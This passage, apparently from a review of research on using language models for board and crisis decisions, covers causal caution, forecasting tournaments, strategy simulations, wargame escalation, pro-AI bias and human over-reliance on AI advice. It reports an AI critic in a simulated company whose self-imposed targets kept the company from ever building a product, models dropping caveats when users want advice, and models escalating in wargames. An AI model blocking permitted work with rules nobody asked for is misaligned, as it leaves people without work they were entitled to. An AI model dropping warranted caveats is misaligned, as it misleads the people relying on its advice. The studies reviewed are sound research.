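| First | The port closes, so ships wait offshore or go elsewhere | Evidence: shipping lines skipped Yantian |
| First | The port closes, so dockworkers infect fewer colleagues | General evidence that less contact means fewer infections, but the size of the effect is unknown if many of them live together |
| Second | Ships go elsewhere, so a neighbouring port clogs up | Evidence: this happened at ports near Yantian |
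| Second | Ships wait, so hospital supplies arrive late | Plausible: it depends on what is in the containers |
| Second | The port closes for two weeks, so casual dockworkers lose pay | Not known yet, but their contracts would settle it |
| Third | The neighbouring port is short of staff, so it hires the idle dockworkers, who bring the virus | Only sounds plausible |
| Third | Supplies arrive late, so hospitals postpone operations | Only sounds plausible until someone checks their stocks |
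| Third | Workers lost pay last time, so they hide their symptoms in the next outbreak | Only sounds plausible |

If the virus reaches the neighbouring port, the committee will come under pressure to close that port too, which would send more ships and workers to a third. A futures wheel would show this reinforcing loop as just another spoke.

If each of three links has a 70% chance of holding once the one before it has held, the whole chain has about a 34% chance of holding (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The diagram doesn't show this, because its outer ring looks as certain as its inner one. Even a link with a precedent can mislead. Freight prices rose while Yantian was restricted, but high demand for goods had already been pushing them up for months, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the port. The last column is therefore the most useful, because the committee can use it to choose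 which phone calls to make before it decides, such as asking the hospitals about their stocks that afternoon.

### Models drop their caution when someone asks for advice

A current model could draft the first two columns of that table in seconds. It could also fill in the third, but may not unless someone asks.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro six pieces of weak evidence about companies that had adopted AI. In one, adopters' labour costs were 15% lower on average, but adopters might also have differed from other firms in size or industry. Half the prompts asked the model to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other half asked for management recommendations that the user could present at a meeting. A response counted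 as showing causal caution only if it named a specific reason for doubt, such as a third factor that drove both trends or causation running the other way, and not if it only gave a vague warning such as "please consider carefully".

Under the academic framing, the four models expressed caution in 92% to 100% of responses. When the user wanted management advice, the rate fell to between 7% and 18%. In five of the six cases, the user assumed that some action would be taken, for example by asking how to explain a proposal effectively, and only 1 of those 200 responses expressed caution. In the remaining case, the user asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 responses did. Okumura noticed this pattern afterwards and had only one open-ended case, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

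The academic prompt told the models to look at causal relationships, so part of the gap reflects whether the user asked for this. The result is still worrying for a board, because a company secretary rushing to prepare a slide won't ask for causal scrutiny either. Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own, although Okumura agreed with 90% of its scores in a blind check of 50. All six cases were also about adopting AI rather than handling a crisis.

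After the model gave its advice, Okumura asked it in one more sentence to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. This restored caution in 71% of Gemini's incautious answers and in 92% to 100% of those from the other three models. The models could evidently have given these caveats from the start. For the port, the committee's staff could first ask which links in the map have evidence behind them and what else could explain that evidence, and then ask what to recommend.

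### Asking a model why it might be wrong

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) proposes an even shorter follow-up, the question in its title. When Hills asked ChatGPT about "too much choice", the idea that people with many options choose less often or are less satisfied, it described the effect, its causes and some ways to avoid it. It mentioned the controversy only when Hills asked whether it could be wrong. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found that the average effect was "virtually zero".

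Hills ran each example more than ten times, with similar results, but this was a demonstration with no comparison group of correct answers. A model can generate reasons to doubt a good answer too, so the reply gives a board some claims to check but is little evidence of whether the original answer was right.

Telling a model to do a premortem doesn't seem to make its forecasts much better. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on 100 yes-or-no questions about future events. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which chance could easily explain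 (adjusted p = 0.774). No other addition helped significantly, and two made the forecasts worse.

There was also no sign that the premortem prompt made the models more hesitant, as premortems do with people. Their forecasts were on average slightly further from 50% with it than with the plain prompt (15.4 points against 13.4). These were 2024 models, and today's models forecast far better. A second study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which added OpenAI's early reasoning models, also found no prompt that reliably helped. Still, a premortem could give a board the useful reasons it wants without improving the final probability.

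A board might instead ask a model which open questions the decision depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) called such a question a crux and tested whether models could name their own in advance. They used 59 college basketball games and 15 events, including the possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines. For each, they asked a model to predict the cruxes. They also had a model make many separate forecasts and extracted the factual questions on which those forecasts differed. Then they pooled the two lists, grouped entries that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained entries from both.

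For the basketball games, 13% of the groups contained entries from both lists. Shuffling the entries between the lists at random would have given 39%, so the lists covered largely different things. For the other events, the figure was 40%, compared with 71% for a random shuffle. Lengthening both lists to up to 25 cruxes each did not close the gap. For Frontier, one predicted crux was whether the airline would keep enough cash to avoid a distress filing, while the forecasts differed over a bankruptcy-risk score calculated from its accounts.

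Most of the models in this study were small. On the 15 events, the model that predicted the cruxes also had not seen the news articles that the forecasts drew on. The basketball test did not have that problem, because both sides worked from the same scouting reports. Cruxes also show only where a model's forecasts differ, so they would not reveal a blind spot that every forecast shared. A board's staff can still use the result by running the full analysis several times in separate conversations and comparing where the answers differ. Reber and colleagues consider these repeated runs unavoidable for high-stakes decisions, but they have not tested whether seeing the cruxes helps a person decide.

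### Checking the lists against experts and events

*Beyond Words* (Esposito and Palagiano, 2024) is the most direct comparison with human analysts, but it is old. It compared several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two risk analysts, and three other experts reviewed the results. The human analysts were more accurate, but the models were faster and their output was easier to act on. Among the models, those that could look up documents before answering were the best at uncovering hidden risks.

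So even in 2024, models could apparently add risks to an expert's list. But two analysts are unlikely to find every risk, and a third might have found some of those the models added. A fairer test for a board would compare adding a model with adding another knowledgeable person.

Models can also miss relevant factors. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes engineers asking a model which environmental factors belonged in an early document on what a system should be able to do. Some of the factors it listed were clearly relevant, but the list was incomplete, and an engineer who accepted it unchanged could have carried the omission into the design.

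Later events are a harder test than expert opinion. *CruxBench* (2026), by Dai, Piao and colleagues, had models propose intermediate questions, or cruxes, for 293 forecasts and scored each one by how far a prediction market moved once the answer was known. The weaker models did no better than a random baseline. According to Reber and colleagues, the strongest scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for choosing the moment at random. (Learning the result of a coin toss is worth one bit.) Models that were more capable in general did better, and good cruxes usually improved the forecasts made with them. The models scored far below a benchmark with hindsight, but this matters less than it may seem because forecasters don't have that information in advance.

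Few studies test consequence maps directly. The closest is *GPS-Bench* (2026), in which models predict how companies, agencies and other actors will respond to a piece of legislation. Each prediction is like one link in a map. The test set has 2,466 pairs of an actor and a bill. Scores combine the share of predicted responses that were right with the share of real responses that the model predicted, and the maximum is 1. Assuming that every actor complies scores 0.12. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.15 without any background on the actors. Among the open-weight models given each actor's record on ten earlier bills, Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, at 0.24.

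Those are poor scores for predicting a single step, and predicting a third-order consequence takes three. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Testing them on past bills would make it hard to tell how much better, because a strong model may have memorized the outcomes. The strongest model that *GPS-Bench* tested, a version of Claude Sonnet, benefited from extra background, but the paper attributes that benefit mostly to memorization.

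### How a longer list can make things worse

Suppose the purchase of a competitor carries ten serious dangers. The directors list 12 risks, which include six of the ten. A model then adds 60 more, of which two are serious dangers that the directors missed and 58 are false alarms. Discussing the additions for a minute each would take an hour. A board with three weeks might find that worthwhile. A crisis team would probably skim the list and might well miss the two serious dangers.

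*GPS-Bench* shows that false alarms can be very common. In slightly more than half of its test pairs, the actor did nothing in response to the bill. In its best-scoring setup, Qwen2.5-72B recognised only 1% of those cases, so it predicted a reaction almost every time. When DeepSeek-V3 received a structural explanation of each actor's past behaviour, it recognised 91% of the cases in which nothing happened but missed almost every real response. A committee mapping the effects of closing a port would get a very crowded diagram from the first setup and a nearly empty one from the second, whatever the closure's actual effects.

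Ranking the risks would help only if the ranking were sound. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts with a panel of experts simulated by a language model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were sometimes as much as 70% lower. If a board ranks risks by multiplying probability by cost, a 2% chance of losing £400 million counts as £8 million and outranks a 10% chance of losing £50 million, which counts as £5 million. If the model underestimates the larger loss by 70%, that risk counts as only £2.4 million and drops to second place. The human experts could have been the ones who were wrong about the quantities, but the simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did, which would have made their consensus look more solid than it was.

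People may also stop searching once they have a list. In experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978, people looked at a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people largely failed to notice what was missing, and car mechanics made the same mistake as students. A model's list of 60 risks under neat headings could likewise lead directors to overlook missing risks, especially if they see it before they have written anything themselves. Adding more risks wouldn't solve this, because a longer list looks even more complete.

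A long list can also serve people who want to stop a plan or weaken it. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes the technique's use on US defence strategies. Miller's team learned something new from each of the couple of dozen reviews it carried out. But Miller and Rosenblum warn that internal opponents could call a strategy obviously flawed because an hour's work turned up a dozen major problems. Someone with a chatbot can now produce 60 in a minute for any strategy. Miller and Rosenblum also worried about leaks, and about participants who water a plan down in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An exercise with a model creates a written record from the start, often on someone else's servers.

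A board can shorten the list by checking each risk against published research. *LITMUS* (2026) automates this for the risks of using language models. It breaks a use into basic tasks, pairs each with possible harms, searches the scientific literature and sorts the passages it finds by whether they support the risk. The results agreed well with human experts and a database of past incidents, but the method struggled where little had been written about a risk. Deleting every risk without published support would therefore remove many false alarms, but also the director's remark about the chief executive and probably most of the black swans.

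## How sound is a language model's own judgement on strategy and crises?

A board that asks a model to suggest more risks can discard the poor suggestions itself. If it asks which risks matter most, or whether to buy a competitor, it is relying on the model's own judgement. The best AI systems now predict ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, and in one test most models were better than investors at picking successful ventures. But boards and crisis teams mostly need to know what their own actions would cause, and the evidence that models can judge this well is much weaker.

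### Three kinds of test

Researchers have compared models' judgements with those of experts, asked assessors to rate how well the models deliberated, and checked whether the models' predictions came true.

The easiest way to measure a model's judgement is to compare it with that of experts. In 2024 Felipe Csaszar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's assessments of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That was impressive for such an early model. But as Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a model and an expert may agree because they share the same biases. Venture capitalists back plenty of start-ups that fail, and a model trained on a lot of their writing could easily pick up their mistakes.

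In the experiment behind *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. According to *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), human experts and AI assessors then judged each board on eight criteria: decision quality, practicality, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. They rated the AI board higher in almost every way. The assessors wrote that the human boards kept going back over their options, made little use of the papers and rarely set concrete targets, while the chatbots cited figures and spelled out next steps. The chatbots did worse on the informal, interpersonal side of governance.

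The criticism of the human directors may well be fair, since many real directors don't read their papers properly either. But none of the eight headings covers whether the decision was right. The assessors praised the AI board for reaching "clear, actionable resolutions", though a board can reach a clear resolution to make a bad acquisition. Hesitation may have been the right response to a hard case. The chatbots also had a built-in advantage on some headings, because they read every page and don't try to dominate the meeting. The experiment had only one AI board and one case, so it is decent evidence that chatbots can hold an orderly discussion but weak evidence about their judgement.

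Ratings can reward the wrong thing. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) simulated a company whose managers, internal critic and board were all language models, and had it choose its business again in each of nine eras from 1990 to 2040. The model that played the company also scored its decisions. In one of the four runs, the critic set numerical targets that every idea had to meet before the company would build any software. The company spent fifty years running small manual trials and never built a product. It still had the highest average score of the four runs, 66 out of 100, for the six eras up to 2026, because the scoring penalised bold claims more than missed opportunities.

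Correct predictions are evidence of good judgement, but a single one could be luck, so a test needs many. The model also must not already know the outcomes. A model trained in 2026 has read about most of the big mergers of the past thirty years, so if a researcher asks it to assess a 2015 merger as if it were still 2015, a correct answer may come from memory. Researchers call this training-data leakage.

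Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Ghosh's company had to work from briefings that contained only facts from before each era began, but a model chose the facts. In one run, the 1990 briefing prominently featured a proposal for linked documents from CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. The proposal existed by then, but a business analyst in 1990 would probably have left it out. In all four runs, the company's scores rose from the early eras to the later ones, while its marks for avoiding hindsight tended to be lowest where its scores were highest. These results can't show whether the scores rose because the company learned or because the model already knew what happened. The cleanest solution is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

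### Picking successful ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde collected forecasts for 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, where the public funds products before they reach the market. All 30 projects launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the forecasts over three days in the autumn of 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and registered them before anyone knew the results. Every forecast was based on the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

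The 19 models compared every pair of projects in both orders, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. They built another ranking from the answers of 346 managers, who each compared three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using AI.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had the highest correlation with the order in which the projects finished, at 0.74, and put 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 and put 67% of pairs in the right order. (The paper also gives 60% for this investor, but 67% fits the correlation better.) The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19 and the weakest investor's had 0.04, neither clearly better than guessing.

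Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three investors slightly favours the models, because the best of a larger group is more likely to have been lucky. However, the average across all 19 models was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's score. The small sample is a bigger weakness, because with only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and that investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

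A board would also have had trouble choosing the right model in advance. The Claude models did well on most general benchmarks but ranked near the bottom on this test, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 other projects, the correlations were somewhat lower and the ranking was only roughly the same.

Investors care most about finding the few big successes, and the results are quite different on that measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926. Csaszar and colleagues calculated how much money each forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers' ranking scored 85%, about the same as many of the leading models, while the best investor scored 50%. But the largest project raised about two fifths of the five most successful projects' total, so a forecaster's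 score depends heavily on whether their picks included it.

Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn that giving a human the final say over a better forecaster can make the result worse. They limit this warning to narrow tasks in which everyone has the same standard information, which boards rarely face. Directors may know things that a 500-word summary would not include, such as that the competitor's founder is about to retire.

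The study supports using a model to do a first screening of acquisition candidates more than asking it whether to buy. The study tested forecasts about Kickstarter projects, where backers decide within weeks and the forecasters had no influence over them. A takeover's success depends for years on how well the buyer merges two workforces, and Csaszar and colleagues name acquisitions as a case that still needs testing.

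### Running a simulated company

A simulation can test a model on a series of decisions in which earlier choices affect later ones. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, gave 34 models a business-school exercise about a battery maker. Over eight periods, the player divides the research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. They hid identifying details so that the models would be less likely to recognise the exercise. Their score combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end.

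OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. It beat the average of 249 MBA students, as did o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The surprise was that more advanced models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. They made high profits but concentrated on the established technology and let the new one lag. (Csaszar and colleagues cite this benchmark as showing that models outperform people, but that is true only of some of the models.)

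Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner on Kickstarter, also scored below the student average here. Either judging ventures and running a company are separate skills, or one of the tests measures skill poorly. There is some reason to doubt the battery exercise. A board that wanted only profit over those eight periods would have been happy with the newer models' choices. Clayton Christensen, who became famous for arguing that successful firms neglect new technologies until it is too late, helped design the exercise. Counting the new technology's revenue in the score favours players who share his view, but in a real market the new battery might have flopped.

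Two other simulations provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. In all 24 eras that Ghosh checked against history, the simulated company scored higher for recognising the coming shift than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for example, a memo suggested ranking search results by what people clicked on, but the board chose to build a system for exchanging business documents. The model scored its own work, and the later runs probably had access to records of the first, so the 24 results are far from independent.

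Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes the older of the two simulations, a car industry in which AI beat human players on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable events. After some early success, GPT-4o pursued growth and profit relentlessly until a market shock ended its run, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. The managers who took part made the same mistake. If models and executives both lean towards the existing business, a board that consults a model about a risky new venture may mistake a repeat of its executives' bias for a second opinion.

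### Forecasting events

Forecasting has much better data, because most tournament questions have a clear answer within months. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus won by 0.26 points per question against a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for that gap, so it was effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

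Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bot matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. On 20 August, a bot was already in first place and AI held five of the top ten positions, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. In the summer of 2025, a bot that combined Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, finds no clear gap between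 AI and people with exceptional forecasting records.

The leading forecasting systems are mostly specialised products. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A director who asks an ordinary chatbot will therefore probably get a somewhat worse forecast than the tournament results suggest, but still a good one.

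A larger problem is that tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A board wants conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to its profits if it buys a competitor. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Models have improved since then, and the institute was preparing a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than the best human forecasters on these questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

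Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a board. If companies tend to buy rivals when their own market is already shrinking, their profits may fall afterwards even if the purchase helped. The board needs to know the causal effect of the purchase.

One possible solution is to have the model make many conditional forecasts that also specify other relevant factors, such as whether the market is shrinking. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a model. At least one company already sells something like this, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. Such a study is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened without the purchase. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision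 and play on. If models do well there, a board would have better reason to trust their answers to "what if we do this?", though a game is far simpler than a merger.

### What simulated crises show

There are few past wars and similar emergencies on which to score models, so researchers have tested them in invented ones. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the two studies that worried people most. In one, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

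Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences between them. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom, so their advice depended partly on which country they were assigned.

Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the Rivera wargame with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether simple changes would make it escalate less. They tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They also added short instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. The table gives the average escalation score per country, on a scale where opening peace talks counts as −2 and a nuclear strike as 60.

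| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on how conflicts escalate helped much less, with a reduction of about 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, the model chose no nuclear action in any of the ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls for restrictions on language models in national security are premature.

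If a short instruction can cut escalation by more than half, the advice depends heavily on whoever writes the prompt, and an instruction to look resolute might raise the escalation score just as easily. As Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would presumably get a very low score. Standing firm is sometimes the right decision, so reducing escalation does not necessarily improve judgement.

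All of these models are far weaker than today's, so their rates of escalation are weak evidence of what a current model would recommend. The differences between models and the effect of a few words in the prompt are better reasons for a crisis team to test the model and instructions it plans to use.

Even a simulation with the latest model would be far from how a real team uses one. In these games the model plays a country and acts, while a real team asks for advice and then argues about it. A separate call to a language model also generates the simulated world's response each day. The university team that simulated its graduation ceremony could compare the results with a real ceremony, but nobody can do that for a nuclear crisis. Most crisis teams also deal with floods, outbreaks or cyberattacks, where there may be no opponent to provoke and the main danger may be acting too late.

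A team can use a rehearsal to check whether a model's advice depends on how the question is worded. For example, it could describe the same invented outbreak to the model ten times, with small changes in wording, and see whether the model recommends closing the port each time. If the recommendation changes, the team knows not to rely on it, though a consistent recommendation could still be wrong.

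### Tilts that appear whoever is asking

Models tend to tilt their answers towards the user's view, but they also have leanings of their own, including a preference for AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, subjects to study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. It was in nearly every list of subjects and start-ups but in only 41% of the investment lists.

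AI may have deserved to be recommended, and the questions asked for the best options "right now", wording that seems to encourage models to recommend AI. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore also asked for figures that they could check against official American records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11% and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only a job's title to that of a matched AI job, the predicted salary rose by 10%, although the real difference in pay within those pairs was under 3%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI courses award, by 28% relative to similar computing courses. The estimates of all 11 models favoured AI on both salaries and credentials.

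The models had little or no time to reason and no access to search, and a board would normally allow both. Still, the tilt towards AI is awkward for boards because so many of the proposals they now consider involve AI. If two plans for cutting delivery costs are equally good and one has "AI" in its title, a model may well favour that one. Staff can easily check for this by removing the word and asking again.

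The tilt is more specific than general optimism about AI. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. A board could therefore get advice that overrates an AI product and underestimates how fast AI will change its industry.

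Models' answers also depend on which evidence they find first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that ten models had to search for the answers. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the supporting and misleading documents changed. When the misleading document came first, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model's result was unclear because some responses were missing.

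Some models adopted the wrong answer because they didn't open the correct document. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it never opened the correct one, and in none of the 58 in which it did. Other models erred even when they opened the correct document. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened it and still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time.

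When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence in full at the start, its order detectably affected only one model. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't exact. The searching models had only three actions before answering, the documents were about 17 words long, and several models often declined to choose. The result still matters for crisis teams, because the first reports of a disaster are often wrong and a model searching the news in the first hour may find little else. A team that already has the field reports would probably do better to give the model all of them together than to let it look for them one by one.

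A long conversation can cause similar problems. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten earlier, unproductive search steps. Eight were then less likely to switch to a more productive line of search than after a neutral record of the same length. The drop was under 20 points for seven of the eight, but 64 for Qwen3-Next. If a crisis team has spent the morning working with a model on a theory that turns out to be wrong, it should probably start a new conversation before asking for other explanations.

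## Do people who consult a model anchor on its answer or accept its mistakes?

A board gains from a model's judgement only if its directors can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. In experiments, people mostly couldn't do this, and followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. They were also more confident than people who had worked alone. People with AI help still do better on average than people without it, so a board has to work out when the help is worth the mistakes that come with it.

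### Measuring how far advice moves people

Suppose a director thinks a competitor is worth £300 million, then learns that a model values it at £400 million and settles on £340 million. The director has moved £40 million of the £100 million towards the model's figure. Psychologists call this proportion the weight on advice, and here it is 0.4:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

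A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

The formula doesn't show whether moving was wise. If the competitor turns out to be worth £420 million, the director should have moved further, but if it is worth £280 million, any movement towards the model was a mistake.

The best weight to give a model's estimate depends on whether the model or the director is usually closer. Suppose their errors are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low. The best weight on the model is then the director's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. If the director is typically wrong by £60 million and the model by £30 million, the weight is 3,600 / (3,600 + 900), or 0.8. If they are equally accurate, it is 0.5. Giving the model more than half the weight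 is therefore reasonable when the model is more accurate than the director.

This calculation fails if the director and the model both relied on management's papers, because any mistakes in those papers would affect both answers and no weighting could remove them. It also needs a track record, which boards lack for rare decisions such as acquisitions.

People can therefore give advice a high weight without overrelying on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling of trust, and notes that ignoring good advice is also a failure. The paper attributes part of the problem to how models write, since a model can state an invented fact as fluently and confidently as a true one. Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from this. In one of the paper's examples,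 lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a model had made up.

Researchers can't calculate weight on advice without an initial estimate. A director who sees the model's figure of £400 million before forming a view has no such estimate, and may anchor on the figure without noticing. To detect this anchoring, researchers have to compare people who saw different figures, or who saw the advice at different times.

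### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

One experiment used this sequence of estimate, advice and second estimate with people much like those who prepare board papers. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes how nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

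The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the people in groups lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the groups' proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

The result on accuracy is limited because every forecast was about the same share over the same month. Lowering the forecasts made them more accurate and raising them made them less accurate, so the price was evidently lower than most participants expected. If Nvidia's share price had risen sharply that month, ChatGPT would probably have looked like the better adviser. The experiment therefore provided hundreds of observations of how managers revise a forecast, but only one test of whether the revisions were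 right. That version of ChatGPT also had no live market data, which a current model could look up.

The shift towards optimism is better supported, because it doesn't depend on how the price later moved. But a rise of $5.11 could mean that managers gave a lot of weight to a slightly higher figure or a little weight to a much higher one. Decimals are also a doubtful measure of confidence, because someone who copies a chatbot's figure copies its decimals too.

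Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extended the rising trend and lacked people's caution about a share that has already climbed a long way. They also think that its detailed answers impressed people, and that people in the discussions restrained each other. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. It also had no group that reconsidered alone, so some of the difference may come from the benefits of discussion rather than from harm done by ChatGPT.

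### Accepting wrong answers

To find out whether people accept a model's mistakes, researchers need to control when it makes them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

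In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It gave a short explanation either way.

People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

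Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to face more wrong answers. A board's feeling of reassurance after consulting a model is therefore not evidence that the model was right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They accept that deferring can be sensible when the system is better. The participants also had no reason to suspect sabotage, and an ordinary chatbot would probably have solved most of the problems, so trusting it was less foolish than the 79.8% figure makes it seem. Even when the chatbot was set to be correct, 29% of the final answers were wrong, mostly because people hadn't consulted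 it.

People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow those answers. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns organisations that the people keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it. On a board, the director who volunteers to ask a model a question could easily be one of those people.

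The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi with questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that usually got these questions wrong, so that relying on it could not be explained as sensible delegation. Accuracy fell from 27% without the model to 9% with it, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

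That last figure should worry crisis teams most. In the first hours of a flood, "we don't know" is often the right answer, and it prompts someone to check the river gauge or phone the hospital. No team would knowingly choose such a poor model, but a model that is good at most questions may be just as bad at the one that a new kind of emergency raises, and the team may have no way to tell.

### Do people take more care when it matters?

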